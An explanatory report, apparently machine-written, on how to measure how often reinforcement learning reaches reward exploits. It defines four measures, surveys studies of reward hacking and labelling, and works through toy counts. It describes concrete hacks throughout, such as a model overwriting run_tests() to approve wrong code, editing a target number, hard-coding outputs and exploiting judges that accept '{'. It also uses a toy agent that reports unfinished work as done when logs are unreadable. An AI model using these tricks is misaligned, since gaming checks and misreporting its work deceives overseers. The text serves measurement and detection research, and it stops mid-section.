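# Experimental designs for measuring how often training reaches reward exploits

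## What "narrow" and "broad" mean for a reward exploit

A reward exploit, or reward hack, is a behaviour that earns an AI model high reward in training without achieving what the designers of the reward wanted. Researchers disagree about how often training reaches one. Some think exploits are isolated points that gradient training will rarely hit, while others think they fill wide regions that training will often enter. People describe the size of an exploit as "narrow" or "broad", but they use these words in at least four senses, and an exploit can be narrow in one sense and broad in another.

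### Reward, policy and weight space

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. For a language model, an action is a piece of text. A rollout is one sampled attempt at one training task. Because the model samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, a hundred rollouts on the same task can all differ.

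*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a coding environment with a simple exploit. The prompt gives the model a programming problem and says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but doesn't show that function. The model can therefore write its own run_tests() that approves anything, and the environment will run it. The reward is 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. A correct program earns 3.5, and so does an incorrect one that compiles and includes a run_tests() that approves it.

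The proxy reward is the score used in training. An experimenter also needs a clean reward to tell the two programs apart. This is a held-out score of the intended task that the exploit cannot raise, and here the real tests alone are enough. An honest solution is a trained policy that earns its reward by doing the intended task.

A neural network computes its policy from a long list of numbers, the weights. A list of N weights is a point in an N-dimensional weight space, and every point in that space fixes one policy. Training moves the model from point to point. Write J(θ) for the average reward of the policy with weights θ. The gradient of J, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

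∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)],

where y is a rollout, r(y) its reward, π(y) the probability that the policy gives it, and E the average over rollouts drawn from the policy. No one can compute that average over every possible text, so the training algorithm estimates it from the rollouts it happens to sample. An exploit that never turns up in the sample adds nothing to the estimate, however much reward it would have earned.

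Once an exploit turns up, training can push the policy strongly towards it, but how strongly depends on what else the policy can do at that point. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm Deng and colleagues used, compares each rollout with the others on the same problem by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model makes 64 attempts at a hard problem, and 63 compile but fail while one rewrites the tests, the mean is about 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.37. The exploit then gets a weight of +7.9 and each failure about −0.13. If 32 of the other attempts had solved the problem honestly, the same exploit would have got only +0.97.

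### Where the dispute comes from

Worry about strange optima predates language-model training. In *Edge instantiation* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that for most goals people might try to write down for an advanced agent, the highest-scoring outcome lies at a "weird extreme" of the space of solutions. Bill Hibbard had proposed giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces would maximize such a goal.

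The reasoning rests on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an optimiser maximises some features of a solution, it tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, an optimiser that maximises the number of smiles would make each smile as small as possible. This explains why the best-scoring result should be systematically odd, whereas vagueness in the word "smile" would explain only occasional odd results.

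Capping the score does not obviously help either. In another example from *Edge instantiation*, an agent must fill a cauldron and gets the full score for four buckets of water, with nothing extra for more. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that fill the cauldron repeatedly.

This argument is about where the maximum lies, so it supports a forecast about training only if training reaches the maximum or gets near it. Yudkowsky's page also describes the problem as much less severe for less advanced agents. Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, conjectured that edge instantiation is an artefact of assuming that an agent must optimise the output of some grader. Turner compares reward to a chisel. It strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action, and the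 trained agent's computations need not resemble the reward. Turner also quotes Richard Ngo's view that one should worry less about "the extreme optima of our objective functions".

Turner's essay is mainly about what trained agents come to care about rather than what behaviour they fall into, but the chisel picture also suggests a claim about exploits. If a game has a glitch that pays a million points after forty exact moves in a row, a policy that makes each move half the time will trigger it about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. No update favours the glitch until it is first triggered, and by then the policy has probably settled into some other way of playing. "Isolated point" seems a fair description of an exploit like that.

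Many exploits are not like that. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses a small grid game called boat race, in which an agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. The designers want the agent to complete laps of the track, but it can collect the points repeatedly by stepping off a single arrow tile and back on. An agent could stumble on this within a few moves. The run_tests() trick also only has to match the honest solution's reward, not beat it, and on a problem the model cannot yet solve, there is no honest solution to match.

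Gradient training can also find exploits that random sampling would hardly ever reach. A tall, thin spike in the reward may have a wide base, and a method that climbs slopes could reach the tip from far away. Whether real reward errors have such bases is an empirical question, and intuition is a poor guide to it. Huang and colleagues point out that the familiar picture of separate basins comes from low-dimensional problems and becomes unreliable in the high-dimensional spaces of modern networks.

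Much of the quarrel comes from confusing how much reward error the available policies allow with which of those policies training reaches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) separates the two. It defines the largest amount by which the proxy reward overestimates the true reward on any policy available within a given budget, and calls this number "a capacity measure, not a claim about what a particular optimizer will find". Suppose the overestimate at distance d from the starting policy is at most ε(d), where ε does not fall as d grows. Then a budget that allows distances up to D allows an overestimate of at most ε(D). Raising D can raise this bound, but the available policies may still lie outside the regions where the errors are. Yudkowsky's argument is about the capacity, while the dispute over narrow and broad exploits is about which of the available policies training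 reaches.

### Four quantities

The reach frequency, F(T), is the probability that an independent run of one recipe reaches onset within T training steps. A recipe is everything the experimenter fixes before the run: the starting model, the tasks and their order, the algorithm and its settings. Runs of the same recipe differ only in their seed, the number that determines their random choices. Onset is the first step at which the share of rollouts that exploit the reward exceeds a stated threshold, which Deng and colleagues set at one half. Of the four quantities, only F(T) bears directly on the claim that gradient training rarely hits exploits.

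An exploit's reach frequency is easy to quote carelessly because it depends on the training setup and on what counts as reaching the exploit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines reachability for task performance relative to the initial checkpoint, the performance measure, the training budget, and the family of permitted procedures, including what supervision they use and when they stop. The remaining randomness has a definite distribution only once these are fixed. Similarly, "this exploit is reached 30% of the time" is meaningful only if the recipe, the threshold and the training budget T are also given.

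The initial exploit probability, p₀, is the chance that one rollout from the starting policy, on a task drawn from the training set, shows the exploit. It bears on the claim that exploits are hard to find by chance. If the policy did not change, n rollouts would contain at least one exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so even a rare exploit is almost certain to appear once n is several times 1/p₀. Because p₀ is an average, it doesn't show how the exploit is distributed across tasks. An exploit that appears in one rollout in a hundred on 1% of the tasks, and never on the rest, has the same p₀ as one that appears in one rollout in ten thousand on every task. Training can reinforce the concentrated exploit much more easily on the few tasks where it appears, and it may or may not spread from there to other tasks.

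The prior volume, V, is the probability that weights drawn at random from a stated distribution produce the exploit. It is relevant to claims that exploiting policies take up little or much of weight space. V matters to the dispute because, under the volume hypothesis, training favours solutions in proportion to the space they occupy.

The definition needs the phrase "from a stated distribution" because plain geometric volume can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this happens when some weight has no effect on the outputs, since it can then change without limit and leave the behaviour the same. They measure volume under the distribution that sets a network's weights before training, which always gives a finite answer. A small V means little by itself, since almost any competent behaviour is rare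 among random networks. It is more useful to compare it with the V of the honest solution.

Local breadth, B(ε), is the size of the region around one trained solution within which behaviour or reward changes by less than a tolerance ε. It bears on the claim that a slight change to the weights would destroy an exploit. Scherlis and Belrose define the region as all the points that can be reached from the trained weights along a straight line on which the change stays below ε. An experimenter must also choose whether to measure change in behaviour or in reward. Unlike a region defined by behaviour, one defined by reward may include policies that behave quite differently, and in the run_tests() environment even honest ones, since they earn the same 3.5.

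A solution's breadth depends on the volume of weights that perform almost as well and on how fast that volume shrinks as "almost" becomes stricter. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the second. Let c be the allowed rise in loss above its minimum (for a reward, the allowed fall below its maximum). For small c, the volume of weights within that limit is roughly proportional to c to the power λ. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the minimum is a round bowl, the area is proportional to c, and λ = 1. If the loss is w₁², the minimum is a valley along which w₂ can change freely. Within any fixed stretch of that valley, the area is proportional to the square root of c, so λ = ½. Making c a hundred times smaller shrinks the bowl's area by a factor of 100 and the valley's by a factor of 10. A lower λ therefore means a broader solution in this sense.

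Local breadth is easy to confuse with the size of the larger region from which training moves towards a solution. Scherlis and Belrose reserve "basin" for that larger region and call the uniformly good area around the trained weights a "neighbourhood". The two can differ enormously in size, so a solution with a small neighbourhood can still have a large basin.

### One exploit, four answers

Suppose a language model that already writes decent code is placed in an environment with the run_tests() loophole. Before any reinforcement learning, it writes its own test function in one out of 10,000 rollouts, so p₀ = 0.0001. The exploit is narrow by that measure, and an experimenter who read a thousand rollouts would probably not see it.

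Now suppose the model trains for 200 steps on 16 problems per step, with 64 rollouts per problem. Of the 204,800 rollouts, about 20 would rewrite the tests even if training never made the trick more common. Some of these occur on problems the model cannot solve, where GRPO reinforces them strongly. If 19 of 20 seeds pass onset by step 200, the estimate of F(200) is 0.95 and the exploit is broad.

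If the weights are instead drawn at random, the network prints gibberish and writes no test functions, so V is too small to observe by direct sampling. The same is true of the honest solution's V, so sampling can't show which of the two is larger. Finally, suppose we add random noise to the weights of one of the exploiting models, up to 1% of their overall size, and it still rewrites the tests whichever direction the noise takes. If the programs of an honest model from the same recipe start to fail at a tenth of that noise, the exploiting model's local breadth is large compared with the honest model's.

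Changing the training recipe can change F while leaving p₀ and V the same. A run cut to 4 rollouts per problem and 20 steps samples 1,280 rollouts in total. Unless training on other behaviour makes the exploit more common, the chance of sampling it even once is about 12%, so F(20) cannot be higher than that. Someone who had measured only p₀ and V would have made the same forecast for both recipes. Outside this invented example, Deng and colleagues also found that the initial rate alone does not determine onset.

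Each quantity therefore needs an experiment of its own.

| Quantity | Symbol | Experiment that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach frequency | F(T) | Train many seeds of one recipe for T steps and count the runs that pass onset |
| Initial exploit probability | p₀ | Sample rollouts from the starting policy before any reinforcement learning and count the exploits |
| Prior volume | V | Draw weights at random from a stated distribution and count the networks that exploit |
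| Local breadth | B(ε) | Perturb the weights of a trained solution until its behaviour or reward changes, or estimate its LLC |

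## Choosing an environment and deciding what counts as an exploit

Measuring reach frequency, initial exploit probability or prior volume involves counting exploits, which requires an environment that contains an exploit and a rule for recognising it. Measuring local breadth requires both too, because the experimenter has to identify an exploiting model before perturbing it. The choice of environment and rule can move an estimated reach frequency most of the way from zero to one without any change to the training itself.

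### Planted and natural loopholes

In many environments, the experimenter plants the exploit. Some contain a single exploit, like Prime Intellect's keyword environment, and others contain many, like the djinn library with its 26 types. The experimenter knows what a planted exploit looks like, so they can write an exact test for it. They can also train the same model on a copy of the environment without the exploit. But the experimenter also decides how easy the exploit is to find. A high reach frequency therefore shows that training can reach that kind of exploit, but not how often it reaches loopholes that engineers leave by accident.

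Environments with planted exploits also have a limited number to find. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares environments based on historical regulations with synthetic and fictional ones built around planted loopholes. In the synthetic and fictional environments, discovery levelled off early, once the models had found the planted loopholes. Under the historical rules, training kept turning up new exploits after the old ones were closed. A count of distinct exploits in a planted environment therefore mostly measures how many were planted.

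Exploitation of natural loopholes is hard to measure. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a study needs a proxy reward that can differ from the true reward, and a true reward that is exact and takes little compute. Ordinary mathematics training doesn't meet the first requirement, because checking the final answer leaves almost nothing to exploit, and production coding environments don't meet the second. The paper therefore uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. A rollout counts as a hack if the returned test passes but the expression does not solve the original problem.

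Defining the hack by its outcome mattered because one of the models never edited the test file. Instead, it changed the target to match the value of an expression it had already found, for example from 57 to 175. A detector that only looked for edits to the test file would have measured a hacking rate of zero for this model, when the real rate was about 60%.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied naturally occurring flaws in language models that judge mathematics answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct, and one judge in the study accepted "{" on 63% of problems. Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell into any of 14 known patterns of this kind, and none of three 300-step control runs reached an exploit. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the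 policy on examples that included the patterns, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data. This planted the policy's tendency to try the loophole, though the loophole itself was still natural. All three of the seeded runs that matched the controls then reached an exploit.

The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the starting policy. In seven pairs the policy found an exploit on the hard problems alone, and in no pair on the easy ones alone. GRPO explains the direction, since an exploit gets more weight when fewer other attempts in its group earn a reward. Early in training the vulnerable judges accepted about 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% to easy ones. In groups of eight rollouts, that gives each accepted rollout a weight of 1.7–2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7–0.8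 on the easy ones. An experimenter who tests a loophole only on tasks the model can already do may therefore conclude that training never reaches it. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.)

The loophole in the run_tests() environment is between planted and natural. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, left it open on purpose, but they consider it close to a mistake a researcher could really make. The tests are defined in code that runs before the model's code, and the model's code can overwrite them. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts. With no intervention, every run they observed had reward hacked after roughly 80 to 100 steps. After training on a copy without the loophole, the model hacked about 0% of the time, so the behaviour came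 from the loophole rather than from coding practice in general.

### Labels in the two LeetCode environments

Deng and colleagues used this environment for most of their 325 training runs, with 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each rollout gets one of three labels. "Correct" means that the code passes every held-out test and is not a hack. "Other" covers wrong answers, code that does not compile and code that runs out of time. "Hack" covers three cases:

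- the code fails the real tests but passes the model's own run_tests();
- the code fails the real tests and the model's run_tests() is harmful, which they call an attempted hack;
- the code passes the real tests, but the model's run_tests() is harmful.

A test function is harmful if it approves a placeholder program that returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The last condition is broad enough that a correct program with three sensible tests of its own could count as a hack, since the real suite typically has dozens of cases.

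The third case, working code with rigged tests, is harder to classify. The code does the intended task and deserves its reward, so strictly it is not a reward exploit. Deng and colleagues count it because it shows an intent to hack. A better reason to count it is that it can be an early stage of the exploit. Wong and colleagues found that, over training, their model came to rewrite the test function in nearly all its responses, including the correct ones, and that in some runs the correct answers with rewritten tests later gave way to plain hacks.

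The two groups label this case differently, which changes the reported hack rate. Wong and colleagues count a hack only if the code fails the real tests and passes the model's own, and they keep a separate label for correct code that also defines a test function. On their evaluation problems, the models trained with the loophole hacked 79% of the time, and another 14% of responses fell under the separate label. Deng and colleagues' rule would also count any of that 14% with harmful tests as hacks, so the same outputs could give a rate anywhere from 79% to 93%. Separate labels are safer because later readers can't split a merged one.

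Deng and colleagues' other environment rewards hard-coding. They prompt the model for the "most minimalist" code that passes the examples shown, and the loophole is that passing those examples alone earns full reward. In one printed rollout, a program that should count the ways to colour a grid returns 3, 6 and 580986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for all others. They call a rollout a hack only if it passes every visible example and none of the held-out tests. They label a partly correct algorithm that misses edge cases "other".

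This strict rule protects against the common mistake of counting buggy code as an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues point out that code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones is often just buggy. In the hard-coding environment, such buggy attempts were relatively common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually came to dominate training. A loose label would have mixed the two and hidden the rise in hard-coding.

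The strict rule also misses some hacks. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer, a program that memorises the two examples and returns "no" for everything else will pass about half of a balanced set of held-out tests, so it will be labelled "other". For their own coding benchmarks, Khalifa and colleagues had a language model read the code and look for copied values. The model's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. They also divided the number of hacks by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests, not by all solutions, because a model that passes nothing would otherwise look perfectly honest. The resulting rate is a sensible description of a model's disposition, but it can't be used as p₀, which is a share of all rollouts.

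### Injecting a known bias into a judge

For open-ended writing there are no tests to rerun. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the exploit countable by building the judge's weakness themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge model scores each response against a list of written criteria, and that score is the clean reward. Another judge checks only for one planted feature. The proxy reward is

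proxy = clean + αb,

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words (lexical bias), blessing phrases (tone), praise of the response itself (self-praise) and a fixed three-part structure (format). Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two task sets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. Six of the eight settings produced hacking. Tone bias on VerInstruct and format bias on HealthBench never did, perhaps because those features are rare in responses to such tasks.

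Onset in CHERRL requires two signals to be high at the same step, after averaging over a five-step window. One is the mean gap between proxy and clean reward. The other is the share of top-scoring responses (proxy score of at least 0.99) that match fixed text patterns for the shortcut. Wang and colleagues combined three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four shortcut thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) and found the onset under all 12 pairs. They used the most frequent step as the reference and the earliest and latest steps as the range.

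The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds of the feature among responses that do the task well, divided by its odds among those that don't.

| Task set | Bias | Onset step | Range over 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
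| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Within each task set, features that tended to appear in good answers were exploited sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature together with the good answers that contain it, before the bonus has had much effect. The order stayed the same when they changed α to 0.3 and 1.0 in some runs. However, there are only six onsets, each from a single main run, and Wong and colleagues report that a single run would often have misled them.

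The range for format bias is wide for a simpler reason: hacking grew slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so the onset step depends heavily on the threshold. It grew slowly because the untrained model produced the format only 66% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked for it outright, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

Five of the paper's authors also labelled the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses from four of the runs. The responses came from before, around and after onset, and the labellers didn't know which period each came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and 34 of the 35 disagreements were between neighbouring labels. So people who know the definition can see the shortcut consistently, but their agreement doesn't establish that hacking began at step 478 rather than step 430.

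CHERRL's reward gap also shows only how common the feature is. Because the proxy is the clean score plus αb, the gap equals α times the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means that about 20% have it. The gap can pass the threshold while the clean reward is still rising. A response that answers a medical question well and ends with a blessing counts towards onset, much as working code with rigged tests does for Deng and colleagues. The clean reward is also a score from a language model, which may itself rate self-praise too highly.

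### How the onset threshold changes the count

Other studies use different thresholds from Deng and colleagues' one-half. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked once a step contains more hacks than correct answers. Lyu and colleagues evaluate the policy every ten steps and require the exploit's share to be at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two evaluations in a row. Someone interested in first discovery might prefer a much lower threshold, such as 2% of episodes.

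The same training data can give different estimates of reach frequency, depending on the criterion for reaching an exploit. Suppose one recipe is run three times. In run A, hacks climb to 80% of rollouts and correct answers fall to 10%. In run B, hacks level off at 30%, with correct answers at 25%. In run C, hacks level off at 4%, with correct answers at 35%. If hacks must exceed 2% of rollouts, all three runs count and the estimate is 1. If hacks must outnumber correct answers at some point, only A and B count and the estimate is ⅔. If hacks must reach half of rollouts, only A counts and the estimate is ⅓.

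When hacks are compared with correct answers, the threshold also depends on how often the model solves the problems. It rises from 5% to 40% if the model solves 40% of the problems instead of 5%. Two recipes with different task mixes could therefore have identical hacking curves but different onsets. This rule is suitable for testing whether cheating has displaced honest work, but it is a poor choice for comparing recipes.

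Noise alone can push a run past a low threshold. Suppose a policy hacks at a constant rate of 1%, and each step has 256 rollouts, the default in the experiments of Deng and colleagues. Passing 2% takes six hacks in one step, which happens by chance about 4.5% of the time. Over 200 steps this is almost certain to happen at least once, so nearly every run would appear to reach onset. Requiring two such steps in a row cuts the chance of a false onset to about one in three. A better remedy is to report the number of runs that reach onset at several thresholds, as CHERRL does for onset times. Lyu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with thresholds from 2.5 to 10 points and reached the same conclusion each time.

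### Correcting for label error

Suppose 1% of rollouts are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts. Among 10,000 rollouts, it would flag 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The measured rate would be 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and 85% of the flagged rollouts would be honest.

Knowing the error rates makes it possible to work backwards. Write π for the true rate, p for the flagged share, Se for the sensitivity (the share of exploits that the detector flags) and Sp for the specificity (the share of honest rollouts that it leaves alone). Then

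p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π),

and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Here that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, as it should be.

Although the formula is exact, its inputs are estimates. If the 5% came from 10 false alarms among 200 hand-checked honest rollouts, the real false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%. The corrected exploit rate would then range from about 3.6% to below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) clips negative estimates to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate is also unstable when the detector's sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, which makes the denominator small.

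*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges that missed most failures in deployed agents, concludes that a rate of zero from such a judge cannot bound the true rate without human labels. That seems right when nobody has tested a detector on the exploit being measured. If hand-checks have shown that the detector catches 90% of cases, zero flags in 10,000 rollouts are good evidence that the exploit is rare.

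When exploits are rare, it helps to filter the rollouts before running the detector. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) had the same problem with police crash reports, where about one in a thousand described the kind of case it was looking for. It applied the correction only within a subset where such cases were far more common. In the run_tests() environment, an experimenter could first use a simple text search to discard every rollout that does not define run_tests(). If 200 of the 10,000 rollouts remain and 100 of those are exploits, a 5% false positive rate produces five false positives instead of 495. The search must not discard any real exploits, because the detector only runs on the rollouts that remain.

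The effect of label error also depends on the onset threshold. With a 5% false positive rate and no exploits, nearly every run would pass a 2% threshold at its first step, and the estimated reach frequency would be close to 1. A 50% threshold is barely affected, since the flagged share reaches one half when the true share is 53%. Measuring the rise from step 0, as Lyu and colleagues do, corrects for a constant false positive rate but not for one that grows as the policy's style changes.

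Their own detectors flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, which puts the false positive rate on that kind of text below about 0.03%. Reference solutions are tidier than what a policy writes mid-training, so two annotators also labelled 150 logged responses blind, and the detectors agreed with their labels on every one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation sample the same way as the data it will be used to correct. For a training run, that means hand-labelling rollouts from early, middle and late steps, because a detector checked only on the starting policy may fail on exploits the policy learns later.

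## Toy environments small enough to check every solution

Experimenters who estimate the prior volume of an exploit in a real network have no known answer to check the estimate against. In a small enough environment, they can check every possible setting of the weights and count those that exploit the reward. This count has no sampling error, so they can test an estimator meant for larger models by running it on the same toy environment and comparing its result with the count. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) tests a formula from statistical physics this way, by going through all 2^N settings of N two-valued weights, for N from 14 to 20, and grouping the settings that produce the same output.

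### Twenty-seven settings of three weights

Imagine an agent with one decision to make, which is whether to report that a task is done. It sees two facts. The input x1 is 1 if the task is finished and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if the log of its work is unreadable and 0 if anyone can read it. The agent reports "done" if

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0,

where w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings.

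Each setting of the weights determines what the agent does in four situations, so finding its rule takes four sums. With w1 = 1 and the other two weights at 0, the sum is 1 when the task is finished and 0 when it isn't. The agent then reports the task as done exactly when it is finished. This is the honest solution, and no other setting produces it. If w2 is also 1, the sum is also positive whenever the log is unreadable. Under this rule, which we call the log rule, the agent reports unfinished work as done when nobody can check.

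The value of b largely determines when the agent reports. When b is 1, the agent reports by default, and only a negative weight can stop it. When b is −1, it reports only if both other weights are 1 and both facts are true.

| b | Never reports | Always reports | Honest | Log rule | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
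| Total | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The nine other rules, such as reporting only when the log is readable, come up once each.

Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for every report, and the four situations are equally common. Always reporting earns 1 on average, the log rule 0.75 and the honest rule 0.5. Always reporting has a prior volume of 4/27, or 14.8%, and the log rule has 1/27, or 3.7%. By this measure, always reporting is a broad exploit and the log rule is a narrow one, though no narrower than the honest rule. Two of the nine other rules also earn 0.75, so an experimenter who counted every rule that earns more than the honest one would get a combined volume of 7/27, or 26%.

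Many weight settings can produce the same policy, and a list of policies doesn't show how many produce each one. Four situations allow 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies, and the 27 weight settings produce 13 of them. Always reporting and the log rule each appear once on the list, so they look equally large. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term "parameter-function map" for the mapping from weight settings to the functions they compute. A list of policies shows what a reward permits, but the volume hypothesis is about weights, so testing it requires counting weight settings.

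Knowing the true volumes makes it easy to check a sampling program. With a thousand random draws, its estimate for always reporting should fall between 12.6% and 17.0% about 95% of the time, so a program that keeps returning 25% has a bug. A small sample can also easily miss a narrow exploit. In 27 random draws with replacement, the chance of never drawing the log rule is (26/27)²⁷, or 36%.

### The same rules with other weights

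The percentages above depend on limiting each weight to −1, 0 or 1. If each weight can also be −2 or 2, there are 125 settings, and the share that make the agent always report rises to 19.2%. If only b gets a wider range, from −3 to 3, a third of the 63 settings make the agent always report, and the share that produce the honest rule falls to 1.6%. Yet either extension adds only one new rule to the agent's possible behaviour, which is to report unless the task is finished and the log is unreadable.

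| Allowed weights | Never reports | Always reports | Log rule | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from −1 to 1 (27 settings) | 44.4% | 14.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| All from −2 to 2 (125 settings) | 36.8% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| w1, w2 from −1 to 1; b from −3 to 3 (63 settings) | 47.6% | 33.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| w1, w2 drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0; b = 0 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |

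Nobody can list the continuous weights in the last row, but a theorem gives their volumes exactly. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) studies a unit like this one with n yes-or-no inputs, no b, and random weights whose distribution is symmetric around zero. It proves that the number of input combinations that get a "yes" is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and flips their signs. Each of the 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns gives a different number of yeses.

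With two inputs, each number of yeses from 0 to 3 has probability ¼. Without b, the agent can't report when both facts are false, so always reporting, the broad exploit in the first count, is impossible. The log rule is then the only rule with three yeses and has probability ¼. The honest rule has two yeses and splits the ¼ for two yeses equally with the rule of reporting whenever the log is unreadable. The log rule is now twice as likely as the honest rule.

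Mingard and colleagues also tested a unit with seven inputs that included b. As they widened the distribution of b, the probability of "never" approached one half, because a large negative b outweighs everything else. The probability of "always" also approached one half, because a large positive b has the opposite effect. A statement that one exploit is four times as large as the honest solution is therefore incomplete without the distribution of the weights.

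### An exact count does not give the reach frequency

In a toy this small, one can also work out exactly where a simple search ends up. In a modified version of the reward, the trainer has a log checker. A report earns 1 if the task is finished or the log is unreadable, and loses 1 if the log shows the task is unfinished. Across the four situations, the log rule now earns a total of 3, while the honest rule and always reporting earn 2 each.

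A search starts at one of the original 27 settings, chosen at random. At each step, it changes one weight by 1, picking the change that raises the reward most and breaking ties at random. It stops when no change raises the reward. Averaged over all 27 starts, the search ends at the log rule 50.6% of the time, at always reporting 29.6% and at never reporting 19.8%. It never ends at the honest rule, because the log rule is one step away and has a higher reward. The log rule, an exploit with a volume of 3.7%, thus has a reach frequency of about one half.

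Gradient training doesn't test every neighbouring setting exactly, so these percentages don't predict results for a language model. But volume and reach are both exact here, so the mismatch between them doesn't come from sampling error.

A similar mismatch appears in the binary perceptron, a much-studied problem unrelated to exploits. A solver must choose n weights, each 1 or −1, to satisfy a set of random constraints whose number grows in proportion to n. Almost every solution is isolated, meaning that any other solution differs from it in a sizeable fraction of the weights. In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Li and Schoenbach (2026) proved that if a method fixes the weights one at a time and never revises them, its chance of returning an isolated solution shrinks to zero as n grows. Yet when there are few enough constraints, one of these methods almost always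 finds a solution, so it must be finding the rare solutions that have others nearby.

*Understanding the computational difficulty of a binary-weight perceptron* (Bi and Zhou, 2019) used a perceptron with weights of 0 and 1 to study two solvers that do revise their choices. These solvers also usually ended in a region dense with solutions.

The isolated solutions are hard to reach, as people who call exploits isolated points would expect. But they also make up nearly all of the solutions, and these methods miss them, so a full count would have been a misleading guide to which solutions the methods find.

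### Counting policies in small decision problems

Studies of reward hacking that enumerate solutions usually list policies. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, so with S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic policies.

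In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, so it has four deterministic policies. They found by computer that only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies without ties can come from a reward function.

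That count covers rankings, but the list of 12 can be used to get closer to a count of exploits. Pairing each ranking as the true reward with each of the 12 as the proxy gives 144 pairs. In 12 of these, the two rankings match. The other 132 are hackable, because two different rankings must reverse at least one pair of policies. In 26 of the 132, however, the same policy ranks first under both rewards, so an agent that fully maximised the proxy would do what its designers wanted.

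Their other example makes the gap more concrete. A robot decides whether to clean each of three rooms, so there are eight policies and 28 pairs of policies.

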